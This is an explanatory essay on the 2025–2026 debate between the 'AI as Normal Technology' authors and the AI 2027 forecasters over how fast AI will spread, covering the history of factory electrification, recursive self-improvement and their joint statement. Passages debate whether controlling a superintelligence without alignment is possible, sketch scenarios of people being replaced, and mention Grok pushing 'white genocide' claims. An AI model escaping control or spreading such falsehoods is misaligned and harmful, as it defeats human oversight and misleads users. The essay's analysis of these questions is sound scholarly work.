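# How the Authors of "AI as Normal Technology" Defended Slow Diffusion as AI Capabilities Rose, 2025 to 2026

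## The two essays of April 2025 and the terms of the dispute

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that artificial intelligence will change the economy and society gradually, over decades, and through the choices of people and institutions, much as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Kapoor is a doctoral candidate there. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published their essay on 15 April 2025. On 3 April, a group of forecasters had published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems surpass people at almost every task before the end of 2027. The two groups have argued in public ever since, and once wrote an article together.

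Narayanan and Kapoor had become known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. Their first book together, *AI Snake Oil*, came out in September 2024, and their newsletter had the same title. The newsletter is now called AI as Normal Technology. On its site, they describe the earlier project as an effort to call out dubious and harmful AI applications already in use, and the later one as more forward-looking.

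"AI as Normal Technology," published in April 2025, runs to about 15,000 words, and its authors said they meant it to state a worldview rather than defend a proposition. They used "normal" to describe AI at the time, predict its foreseeable future, and prescribe how to treat it. They argued that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, and that this requires no drastic policy or technical breakthrough. The prediction covers what they considered the median outcome, but they gave no probabilities and left out military AI. They also declined to predict beyond a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 but still under human control. The essay is therefore hard to score as a forecast, although they said they had tried to include predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

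In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), the columnist Ethan Zuckerman sympathised with the argument but objected to the word "normal" in the title. His example was Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which for about a day in May 2025 answered most questions, even ones about the weather, with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Earlier machines did not fail like that, and Zuckerman thought "normal" implied that AI would behave in ways people already understood. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had never meant mundane or predictable. They expect AI to have unforeseen social effects, as powerful technologies from the car to social media have had. They added that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, but they doubted it would convey their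 opposition to treating AI as an exception.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he thought the company was taking unacceptable risks, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and Romeo Dean. According to dkalish's summary in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they predicted that by March 2027 an AI system would program better than any person and thirty times as fast, and that a superintelligence able to take over most economically productive work would soon follow. In their scenario, the United States and China then enter an arms race, which leads to one of two endings, with people either prospering alongside far more capable machines or being replaced by them.

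The scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. When AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts across the board was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's was 2031, according to a note in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an article the two groups later wrote together in Asterisk. The first public debate between the two sides was on 6 May 2025, when Lifland faced Kapoor at an event held by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. dkalish reports that Lifland granted that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but thought continued rapid progress much more likely.

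Narayanan and Kapoor say that capabilities are easier to foresee than consequences. One of their favourite examples is an essay Kokotajlo published in 2021 about what 2026 would look like. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate and its social predictions mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast discussion with one of them. The example illustrates their claim, but one forecaster's record is weak evidence for it.

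### The vocabulary

A general-purpose technology is one used in nearly every part of the economy. Electricity is the standard example, and Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, writes that Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a technology in line with electricity, the car and the internet. *AI 2027* agrees that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, but differs on what comes after that.

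In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process by which a technology comes to have effects into stages. Invention means new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation means the products that companies build on those methods. Adoption is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and it may require firms to reorganise and legislators to change the law. Deployment, a word both sides use constantly, means only that a company makes a capability available to its users, which it can do for millions of people in a day. Full diffusion also requires people to use the capability regularly and productively, and to change how they work in order to do so.

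Narayanan gave a version that uses software as its example in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Models improve, and companies turn them into coding agents. Engineers then experiment with the agents, at first letting them write code freely and later using them with more discipline. Adaptation comes last, when the structure of the industry itself changes. For example, firms might stop buying software and have agents write it instead. Narayanan expects this stage to take decades and thinks it has not really begun, even among programmers.

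The weight of a piece of evidence depends on which stage it describes. The quick uptake of coding agents would count heavily against the normal technology thesis if diffusion meant the number of people using a tool. But if diffusion means reorganised work, that uptake is only an early step, and it may take many years to learn whether the thesis was right.

A benchmark is a standard set of test problems with a scoring rule. The joint article likens it to an exam for AI systems instead of students. Benchmarks have made AI progress easy to chart, but researchers also ask about their construct validity, meaning whether they measure what people take them to measure. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is remarkably little evidence of whether it could practise law.

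A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It uses more computing power on each question, and the method has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. A coding agent writes software, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, over many steps and with little supervision. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes how coding changed at the company. Until 2023 its staff wrote code by hand, for the next two years they copied snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes whole files.

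Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the automation of AI research by AI systems, so that each generation helps to produce a better one. The term covers a wide range. At one end, Narayanan said in his keynote, a program tries out many small changes to a model and keeps those that work, which engineers have done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas now improve it. Practice in 2026 lies between the two. According to Der Spiegel (2026), Anthropic says that its developers use AI to write more than 80 percent of their code, yet they must still check it line by line. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates the research, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the AI systems to hold it back.

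Because artificial general intelligence (AGI) has many meanings, the joint article defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. Such AI must also be able to learn, adapt to new situations and work without supervision.

### The events the authors had to answer

Four developments in AI capability run through the later argument.

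- September 2024 to April 2025: OpenAI releases o1, the first prominent reasoning model, and DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 follow.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5, which many observers find a smaller step than they had hoped for.
- Late 2025 onwards: coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor spread rapidly among professional programmers.
- 2026: AI systems prove a succession of hard mathematical results that people had been unable to settle.

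The first of these was under way when the essay appeared, and o3 came out one day later. GPT-5 differed from the others because disappointment with it seemed to support Narayanan and Kapoor, and some readers moved towards their view. Narayanan and Kapoor told those readers that they might have misunderstood the thesis, which concerns what happens after a capability exists and so isn't strengthened by a weak model. Their reply is consistent, but it is also convenient, because the same reasoning means that a strong model doesn't count against the thesis.

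Narayanan and Kapoor agree with AI enthusiasts that programmers have adopted coding agents quickly. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) is a programmer's account of a month of intensive use in late 2025, after which it seemed obvious to the writer that the economics of producing software had changed. A year on, the same writer was working with an in-house tool that runs anywhere from two to more than a hundred copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, at once. The tool belongs to a hedge fund that has bet on AI and pays the writer as a consultant, so the account warrants some skepticism. But in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) also call adoption in this profession exceptionally rapid, though they dispute what it means for jobs.

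*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) gives one example of how fast AI advanced in 2026. In January, the political scientist Andy Hall tested whether AI could carry out an empirical study and write it up, and concluded that it was coming for the social sciences like a freight train. By November, the same exercise seemed almost trivial to him, and AI was solving unsolved mathematical problems "at a remarkable clip".

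### The authors' texts, 2025 to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor answered these events in instalments while turning the essay into a book, which they planned to publish in 2027.

- 15 April 2025, *AI as Normal Technology*. The original essay: the speed of progress, a world with advanced AI, the risks, and policy.
- 9 September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The authors renamed their newsletter after the essay and boiled the thesis down to a causal claim: AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so society has many chances to shape the result. They called this a very weak claim and observed that many readers found it almost tautological.
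- November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, drafted this joint statement and signed it with the authors and with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen. All six agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be one if it were to arrive and enter use in the near future.
- April 2026, the start of CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, messy tasks in real settings. In the first test, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, report that an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with two errors, one of which a person had to fix.
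- 11 June 2026, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. The authors' case that coding agents speed up only the middle part of a programmer's job.
- 13 July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* Narayanan's keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.
- August 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. This summarises an experiment that Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe in full: agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors rejected the results.
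- 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The three announced STABL, a non-profit laboratory that will study the bottlenecks between AI capabilities and their effects. They wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

The authors' wording on self-improving AI shifted a little. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan called it correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the example. The change is smaller than it looks, because a footnote to the joint statement already quotes the authors as saying that they are more likely to be wrong if RSI is achieved. Still, the later wording gives critics a condition to watch for.

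Neither side predicted that AI would stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that capabilities would probably increase indefinitely, and that their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. In the joint statement they accepted that AI might outscore the best human experts on every leading benchmark of the day by 2027 or 2028. A run of startling results in mathematics or programming therefore does not contradict what they predicted.

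Yet "AI as Normal Technology" also contained judgements that rapid progress could prove wrong. It described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, and raised the possibility that research on AI methods was in a rut. The stages may also be less separate than the scheme suggests. A more capable model might be easier to trust, or might do much of the work of fitting itself into an organisation, and then a surprise at the first stage would be evidence about the later ones. On the other hand, every year in which models improve sharply while most workplaces change little can be counted as support for the essay. This leaves open what someone who predicted slow effects should conclude when capabilities rise faster than most people expected.

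## The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because they think most of the delay comes from testing, habits, organisations and law rather than from the technology itself. A better model shortens few of these delays. The two base their view partly on economic history and partly on how AI systems learn and fail.

"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses "normal" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. It counts electricity as a normal technology too, so the word sets no limit on how large AI's effects will be. The word does rule out technological determinism, the idea that a technology's own logic determines what happens to society.

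Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of gradual change depends partly on people following their advice to keep control of AI. They wrote in September 2025 that many limits on the power of AI systems are external to those systems, and should be. For example, they doubt that societies will let developers rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations, and they think societies would be right to refuse. If governments gave up such limits, AI could spread faster, and the prediction could fail even if Narayanan and Kapoor had judged the technology correctly. They accept this, and say that political choices could bring about even the future described in AI 2027.

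### Four stages and what slows each one

The authors adapted their model from diffusion-of-innovations theory, which Everett Rogers popularised in a 1962 book about how new ideas spread through a society. They also credit Jeffrey Ding, who studies technology and competition between great powers. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises Ding's argument that in past technological revolutions, the countries that gained power were those whose institutions could spread a technology through the economy, whether or not they had pioneered it.

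In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan followed one example through all four stages and listed what slows each one.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without a tool | Unreliability; the last mile of development |
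| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software made for each person or team | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Progress in methods such as large language models can slow when researchers crowd around the same ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has now dominated for most of a decade despite well-known limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers were doubling their output of papers in less than two years. But a field can also crowd around an idea that keeps working, so crowding is weak evidence of a coming slowdown, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend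 on it.

A code editor turns a language model into something a programmer can use. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that more general methods can make products easier to build, and language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. But social media recommendation systems still need roughly a million lines of surrounding code, even though the models they use are increasingly general.

Reliability is another obstacle. An agent with 70 percent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 percent of tasks, in which case a company could give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time at any task, in which case nobody could let it do important work unsupervised. Narayanan said in his 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases.

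Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. They have to find out what it is good for, change their habits and learn its risks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant release has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Buyers of early home computers had years to get used to them while prices fell, whereas AI users must keep deciding whether to try something new. The authors think this is why AI seems to spread so quickly, though its actual speed is disputed.

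In this example, adaptation might mean making software for each team's own needs. If agents could write ten-million-line programs without filling them with bugs and security holes, it would make less sense for billions of people to share one product.

Narayanan and Kapoor find institutions harder to predict than users, because institutions often need many parties to act together. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. But laws can also speed adoption. In 2000, the United States gave electronic signatures legal force, which helped online commerce. In 2016, its aviation regulator set rules for small drones, and registrations rose rapidly. A government that wanted faster diffusion could therefore remove some of the limits at this stage.

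The authors give another reason to doubt that AI will automate much of the economy at once. When machines take over a task, its price falls, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. This changes which tasks are valuable, so a system that could do all the valuable work of 2025 might still leave people plenty to do in 2035. This argument depends on people continuing to find work at which they have an advantage.

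### Why electric motors gained factories so little at first

The authors' main historical example is the electrification of American factories. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how a factory worked before electrification. One steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room could stop until someone repaired it.

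Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883. They usually replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. A single motor in a textile mill might drive more than a thousand looms. Factories kept the same layout and still wasted energy turning shafts for idle machines.

Energy was also too small a cost for savings to matter much. Devine found that fuel for generating electricity usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost. Even factories that went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft typically saved only 20 to 25 percent of their coal, which was less than 1 percent of total cost.

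The larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and move one machine without stopping the others. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so a factory might need five to seven times as much motor capacity as before. But in 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The head of one locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

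Adoption took much longer. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

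In his keynote, Narayanan said it took 40 years to recognise that electricity was a very different technology and to reorganise factories around it. He compared the early motors to the AI agents that companies now advertise as drop-in replacements for workers. The comparison is useful, but it combines the delay in recognising how electricity differed with the delay in reorganising factories. Engineers understood the advantages of separate motors well before the 1920s. According to Devine, most observers by 1904 expected these motors to eventually drive nearly all large machine tools. Much of the 40 years therefore passed after experts knew roughly what to do.

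David and Wright say the later delay was mainly due to money and institutions. Manufacturers had little reason to scrap old plants that still worked. Electricity did not become much cheaper until after the period from 1914 to 1917, when utilities built large central stations and largely escaped control by town governments. In the 1920s, companies invested heavily in new plants. Wages also rose sharply after mass immigration from Europe ended, and employers began to hire more selectively and keep workers longer. They attribute the surge in productivity to both electrification and these changes in the labour market.

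Some of what delayed electrification has no close equivalent in AI. An office can start using a chatbot without moving to a new building, and the internet already delivers the service. Price may also be a smaller obstacle. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed an agent that was reliable but too expensive to sell, and Narayanan did not expect cost to remain a significant barrier for long. The need to redesign jobs, retrain people and change what managers check does seem to apply to AI. The electricity example therefore gives good reason to expect a delay, but little reason to expect it to last 40 years.

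It also gives less support to gradual change. Productivity hardly responded for decades and then surged within a single decade, when growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Slow diffusion can end in rapid change, and people may have little warning before it comes.

### Learning inside real organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI, unlike electricity, has to learn from the organizations that use it. This gives them a reason, independent of historical precedent, to expect slow diffusion.

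"AI as Normal Technology" compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing program. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and with enough computing power it became better than any person within hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let a car drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software. The process took more than two decades. A lost game of chess harms no one, but a crash can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little in each round.

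Most office work is less dangerous than driving, but mistakes can still be expensive. Much of what an organisation knows is also tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down, so a model cannot learn it by reading. It may have to learn separately in each industry and, for complex tasks, in each organisation. Privacy worries and rules on sharing data limit how far one company's experience can help another. Narayanan summarises the argument in his World Bank slides by saying that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing.

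Cotra asked whether AI might get round the speed limit by learning general skills in games, code and other simulations, where mistakes do little harm, and then applying them to messier work. Narayanan agreed that this would be strong evidence against the limit, as would truly convincing simulations. He added that the harm errors cause matters separately from the difficulty of collecting data. In his experience, tools that research a question and write a report were more useful than agents that shop online, because a flawed report does less damage than a wrong purchase.

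Some knowledge requires real-world experiments. Researchers must give a new drug to patients before they know whether it works, and trials often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people. AI might suggest better drugs or design better trials, but researchers would still have to wait five years to see how a drug affects patients' health after five years.

### Human ability and superintelligence

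Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that a sufficiently intelligent AI would overcome these limits. They call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. It places species on a single scale of intelligence, with AI eventually far above humans, but they argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure them on one scale.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have more knowledge and better tools. They would seem superintelligent to someone from the ancient past. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so better AI increases human ability too. They therefore want to compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which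 the AI would be more intelligent. By September 2025, they were calling superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition.

The authors think most tasks are unlike chess, where computers calculate so much faster than people that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Some tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. For example, chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead. Others, such as medical research, are limited by a lack of knowledge that only experiments can supply. When speed matters, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can automate the fast part and supervise the rest. The authors made two testable predictions based on this view, one about forecasting political events and one about persuading people to act against their own interests.

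Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, replied that humans faced no evolutionary pressure to become as good as possible at forecasting, so AI could well do better. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had missed their point, because human performance depends on training, data and tools and keeps improving. They are right that human ability is not fixed, but comparing modern people with their ancestors shows only how much tools can add to one kind of brain. A different kind of mind might get more out of the same tools, and their argument gives no general reason to rule that out.

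*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related worry. When machines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains. The writer asks what work will be left if machines replace brains too, and doubts that "normal" describes such a future. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. People can keep this work only while they, with whatever tools they have, do it better than AI systems alone.

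Cotra suggested that competition could leave human chief executives in charge only on paper, following AI advice on every important decision. Narayanan said the world was definitely heading that way, over decades, and compared it to how companies now depend on the internet. He was not sure it was a safety risk. But people at companies that depend on the internet still make the decisions themselves, and Cotra thought they might stop doing so with AI.

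### If AI could do the adapting

The claim that diffusion will take decades rests mostly on history. Narayanan and Kapoor say they assume AI is similar enough to past technologies for established patterns to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. This is a reasonable starting point, though an electric motor could not redesign a factory floor or train its workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that some forecasters think advanced AI could adapt itself to an organisation, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job. If so, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread.

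Several of the limits would then weaken at the same time. Developers may reduce unreliability, which is a property of the AI systems themselves. An agent that learned a company's unwritten practices as a new employee does would need much less special development for each customer. It could shorten the learning curve by teaching its users or adjusting to them. It might also propose a better way to organise the work, although managers would still have to agree and staff would have to cooperate.

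New companies could avoid much of this adaptation. Some of the early gains from electricity came in factories designed around it from the start. A firm that begins with AI agents has no old routines to replace and can take customers from firms that do. This might still be slow, since new firms need money, customers and sometimes licences. But it means AI can spread through an industry before the slowest established companies adapt.

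Other limits would remain even if AI were very good at adaptation. Patients in a trial would still need time to respond to a drug, courts would have to decide who pays for mistakes, and someone would have to build power lines. Legislators could also refuse to let AI do certain jobs, however well it did them. These limits are a stronger reason to expect slow change in medicine, law and heavily regulated industries than in work done entirely on computers.

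Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about which kind of change matters most. Cotra accepted that AI would take a long time to replace every job, because cautious users in fields such as medicine and law would slow the process. She was more interested in where the first explosive consequences might occur. Criminals do not wait for regulators, and AI companies can use their own systems for research before anyone outside has adapted to them. Narayanan predicted that the effects on the rest of the world would still be gradual, whatever happened inside the companies. His evidence from factories and self-driving cars applies mainly to the rest of the world, and much less to a company that is the first to use the AI it develops.

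## The AI 2027 authors' case and the joint statement

The AI 2027 authors accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow institutions. They think this slowness matters less than it seems because, in their account, the decisive step happens inside a few AI companies before most of the economy is involved.

In a debate with Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast, Kokotajlo summarized the argument. AI companies first automate coding, which speeds up their research, and then build AI that can do all of the research. That AI speeds up the work again, until the companies have superintelligence, which he defined as AI that is better than the best humans at every important cognitive task. In the scenario, all of this happens in 2027, and the economy changes only in 2028. When Narayanan predicted that the world of 2027 would look much like the world of 2025, Kokotajlo replied that he thought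 so too. Both sides therefore expect ordinary firms to adopt AI slowly before superintelligence, so slow adoption in that period cannot settle their disagreement.

Kokotajlo also expects bottlenecks after superintelligence, but he thinks it would still fully automate the economy in about a year rather than 20. He imagines a million copies of an AI that thinks about 50 times as fast as a person and learns from less data.

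Kokotajlo explained where some of these numbers came from. The group estimated that AI research would go about 25 times as fast once AI was slightly better at it than the best human researchers. One of their methods was to treat AI researchers working at 30 times human speed as a company that does everything 30 times as fast but has one-thirtieth of the computing power for each experiment. They had asked researchers at AI companies how much their work would slow down with less computing power, and they used the answers to reduce the figure of 30. Another method was to look for savings at each step of the research process. Kokotajlo called these hasty back-of-the-envelope calculations. They also extrapolate to a laboratory unlike any the researchers had worked in, so they are better evidence that AI would speed up research than of how much it would.

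The group started its forecast for the wider economy from the Second World War, when American factories switched from making cars to making aircraft. Kokotajlo reasoned that the best people in a field often work several times as fast as ordinary professionals, and that superintelligent AI might be three to five times as fast as the best people. He also assumed that fear of China would lead the US president to cut regulations and set up special economic zones for AI companies.

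Narayanan objected that such a forecast could help bring about the race it describes, since each country would give up its safeguards only if it expected the other to do so. He also doubted that making workers faster would make their institutions faster. For example, one surgeon may be much quicker than another, but surgery is a small part of what a hospital does. These are good objections to the idea that the economy could be transformed in one year, but they do not address the earlier step, in which a company uses its own AI to improve its AI.

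### Alexander's six objections

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander set out the AI Futures Project's objections to six claims he found in the original essay.

Alexander first disputed the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Alexander replied that they had picked the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that buys a tool for detecting sepsis has to hold meetings, hire specialists and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. Alexander, a doctor himself, wrote that he and growing numbers of his colleagues do so. He thinks AI spreads easily because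 it is general and somewhat like a person, so people can consult it as they would a junior colleague. He cited surveys showing heavy use among doctors, lawyers and programmers.

Alexander added that most of the AI 2027 story needs only AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation, are unusually good at using AI, and already work with their own latest models. With superintelligence, they could overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Alexander also said that when Narayanan and Kapoor left out military AI, they left out the main reason for an arms race.

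Alexander gave a different reply to the claim about speed limits. Self-driving cars took two decades to learn from real roads, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He concluded that the cars progressed slowly because current AI needs so much data, and he saw no reason why future systems should need that much, or even as much as people do. A reader who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected in a comment on the essay that learners seem to bring much of the skill with them, perhaps from evolution, so their speed may be weak evidence of how much data the skill requires. Even if Alexander is right about driving, an AI that learned more from each patient in a drug trial would still have to wait for the results.

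Alexander called self-improvement "our key point of disagreement" and complained that Narayanan and Kapoor had treated it as a minor issue. They had predicted a gradual increase in automated research instead of a single moment when AI starts to improve itself. He agreed that there would be no such moment, but argued that change without sudden jumps can still be very steep, like an exponential curve or the face of Mount Everest.

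Alexander answered the claim that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible by citing a 2017 spoof paper, which used the same kind of reasoning to show that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has several dimensions too, and one can argue about whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. Similarly, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. Alexander also doubted that human ability is close to any natural limit. In forecasting, talented amateurs known as superforecasters outperformed professional pundits, and were then outperformed by teams with software. Another comment by the same reader weakens this argument. Athletes keep breaking records by smaller and smaller margins, so a long run of new records is compatible with a limit just above the present level.

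The fourth dispute is over safety. Alignment means training an AI system to follow human values and intentions, while control means limiting and monitoring what it can do, whatever its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think control is enough. Alexander agreed that control helps while AI is roughly as capable as people, and in the AI 2027 scenario a mediocre control system gives humanity the time it needs to survive. But he said that relying on control against a superintelligence is like relying on a good password against a national intelligence service. Spy agencies also work hard to make sure their own agents are loyal, which is closer to alignment.

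Alexander's last two objections were about acting under uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor had called catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They contrasted it with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. Alexander thought the two differed only in degree. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent and another quarter above 40 percent. He also wrote that being very unsure of a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent, and recalled people who dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020 because predicting a pandemic still required unproven assumptions.

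Alexander also read Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that society need not prepare for distant risks. They had given no dates, so he guessed from their comparison with industrialisation and electricity that they expected truly transformative AI in 50 to 100 years. He argued that people should start preparing early even on that timeline, as they now wish earlier generations had done for climate change and antibiotic resistance. This is his weakest objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended building resilience now. Alexander noted that many of their proposals matched his group's, and he called the two perhaps 75 percent allies.

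### The reply of September 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us", and that they would not answer it point by point because they would probably talk past him too. They preferred moderated conversations, and said they had taken part in eight to ten over the previous year. They did answer him on self-improvement, diffusion and the limits of human forecasting.

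Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is fair. They had predicted slow diffusion in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and Alexander answered as though they had said people would be afraid to use AI at all. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the diagnosis, so that kind of use doesn't contradict their prediction. They also had a good answer on forecasting, because they had never assumed that biology fixes human ability.

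On self-improvement, they mostly restated their position that the main obstacles lie outside the AI systems. They added that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement and might be worse than other scientists at finding new approaches. But they did not say which outside obstacle would stop a company that builds the AI, runs it on its own computers and is its first user. A shortage of computing power or real-world data might, but that needs a separate argument. They also conceded that self-improving AI would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, so it is hard to see why it would not be a crux.

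Their reply answered Alexander on diffusion in dangerous work and on human ability, but did not address data efficiency, the comparison with spies, or the two objections about risk. On control without alignment, they said only that it did not seem "particularly hard", which repeats the claim Alexander had attacked. They explained these omissions by saying that the two sides hold different worldviews, each with its own vocabulary and reading of the evidence. They may be right, but Alexander's question about data efficiency makes sense in either worldview, and researchers can measure how much data a system needs.

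### What the six writers agreed on

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. Larsen, Kapoor, Carlini and others looked for strongly held differences about the near future and were surprised to find hardly any. The statement, written by six people, was published in Asterisk in November and listed 11 points of agreement.

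They began with the period before strong AGI, which they also called "humans in the cloud". Until then, they wrote, people whose tasks are automated will probably be able to move to other tasks, and industries will hand over work to AI gradually, as they come to trust it and build the systems it needs. They said the same of AI research, where automating one part makes another part the bottleneck, so progress speeds up, but not dramatically. This was a concession by the AI 2027 authors, although they added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

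Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in return that their usual reason for expecting people to keep finding work would not hold under strong AGI. Such AI would by definition be at least as good as the best people at learning and adapting, so it would also be better at moving to new tasks as old ones are automated. They accepted that if companies developed and deployed it within a decade, "things would not be normal at all".

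The six allowed that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system might beat the best experts on every benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, including tests of programming and AI research and the ARC-AGI puzzles. But they disagreed about what such scores would mean. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks have poor construct validity, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The AI 2027 authors accept that there is a gap between test scores and usefulness but think it is smaller. They regard some of the tests, such as RE-Bench, which sets AI systems research problems, as important evidence of how close companies are to automating their own research.

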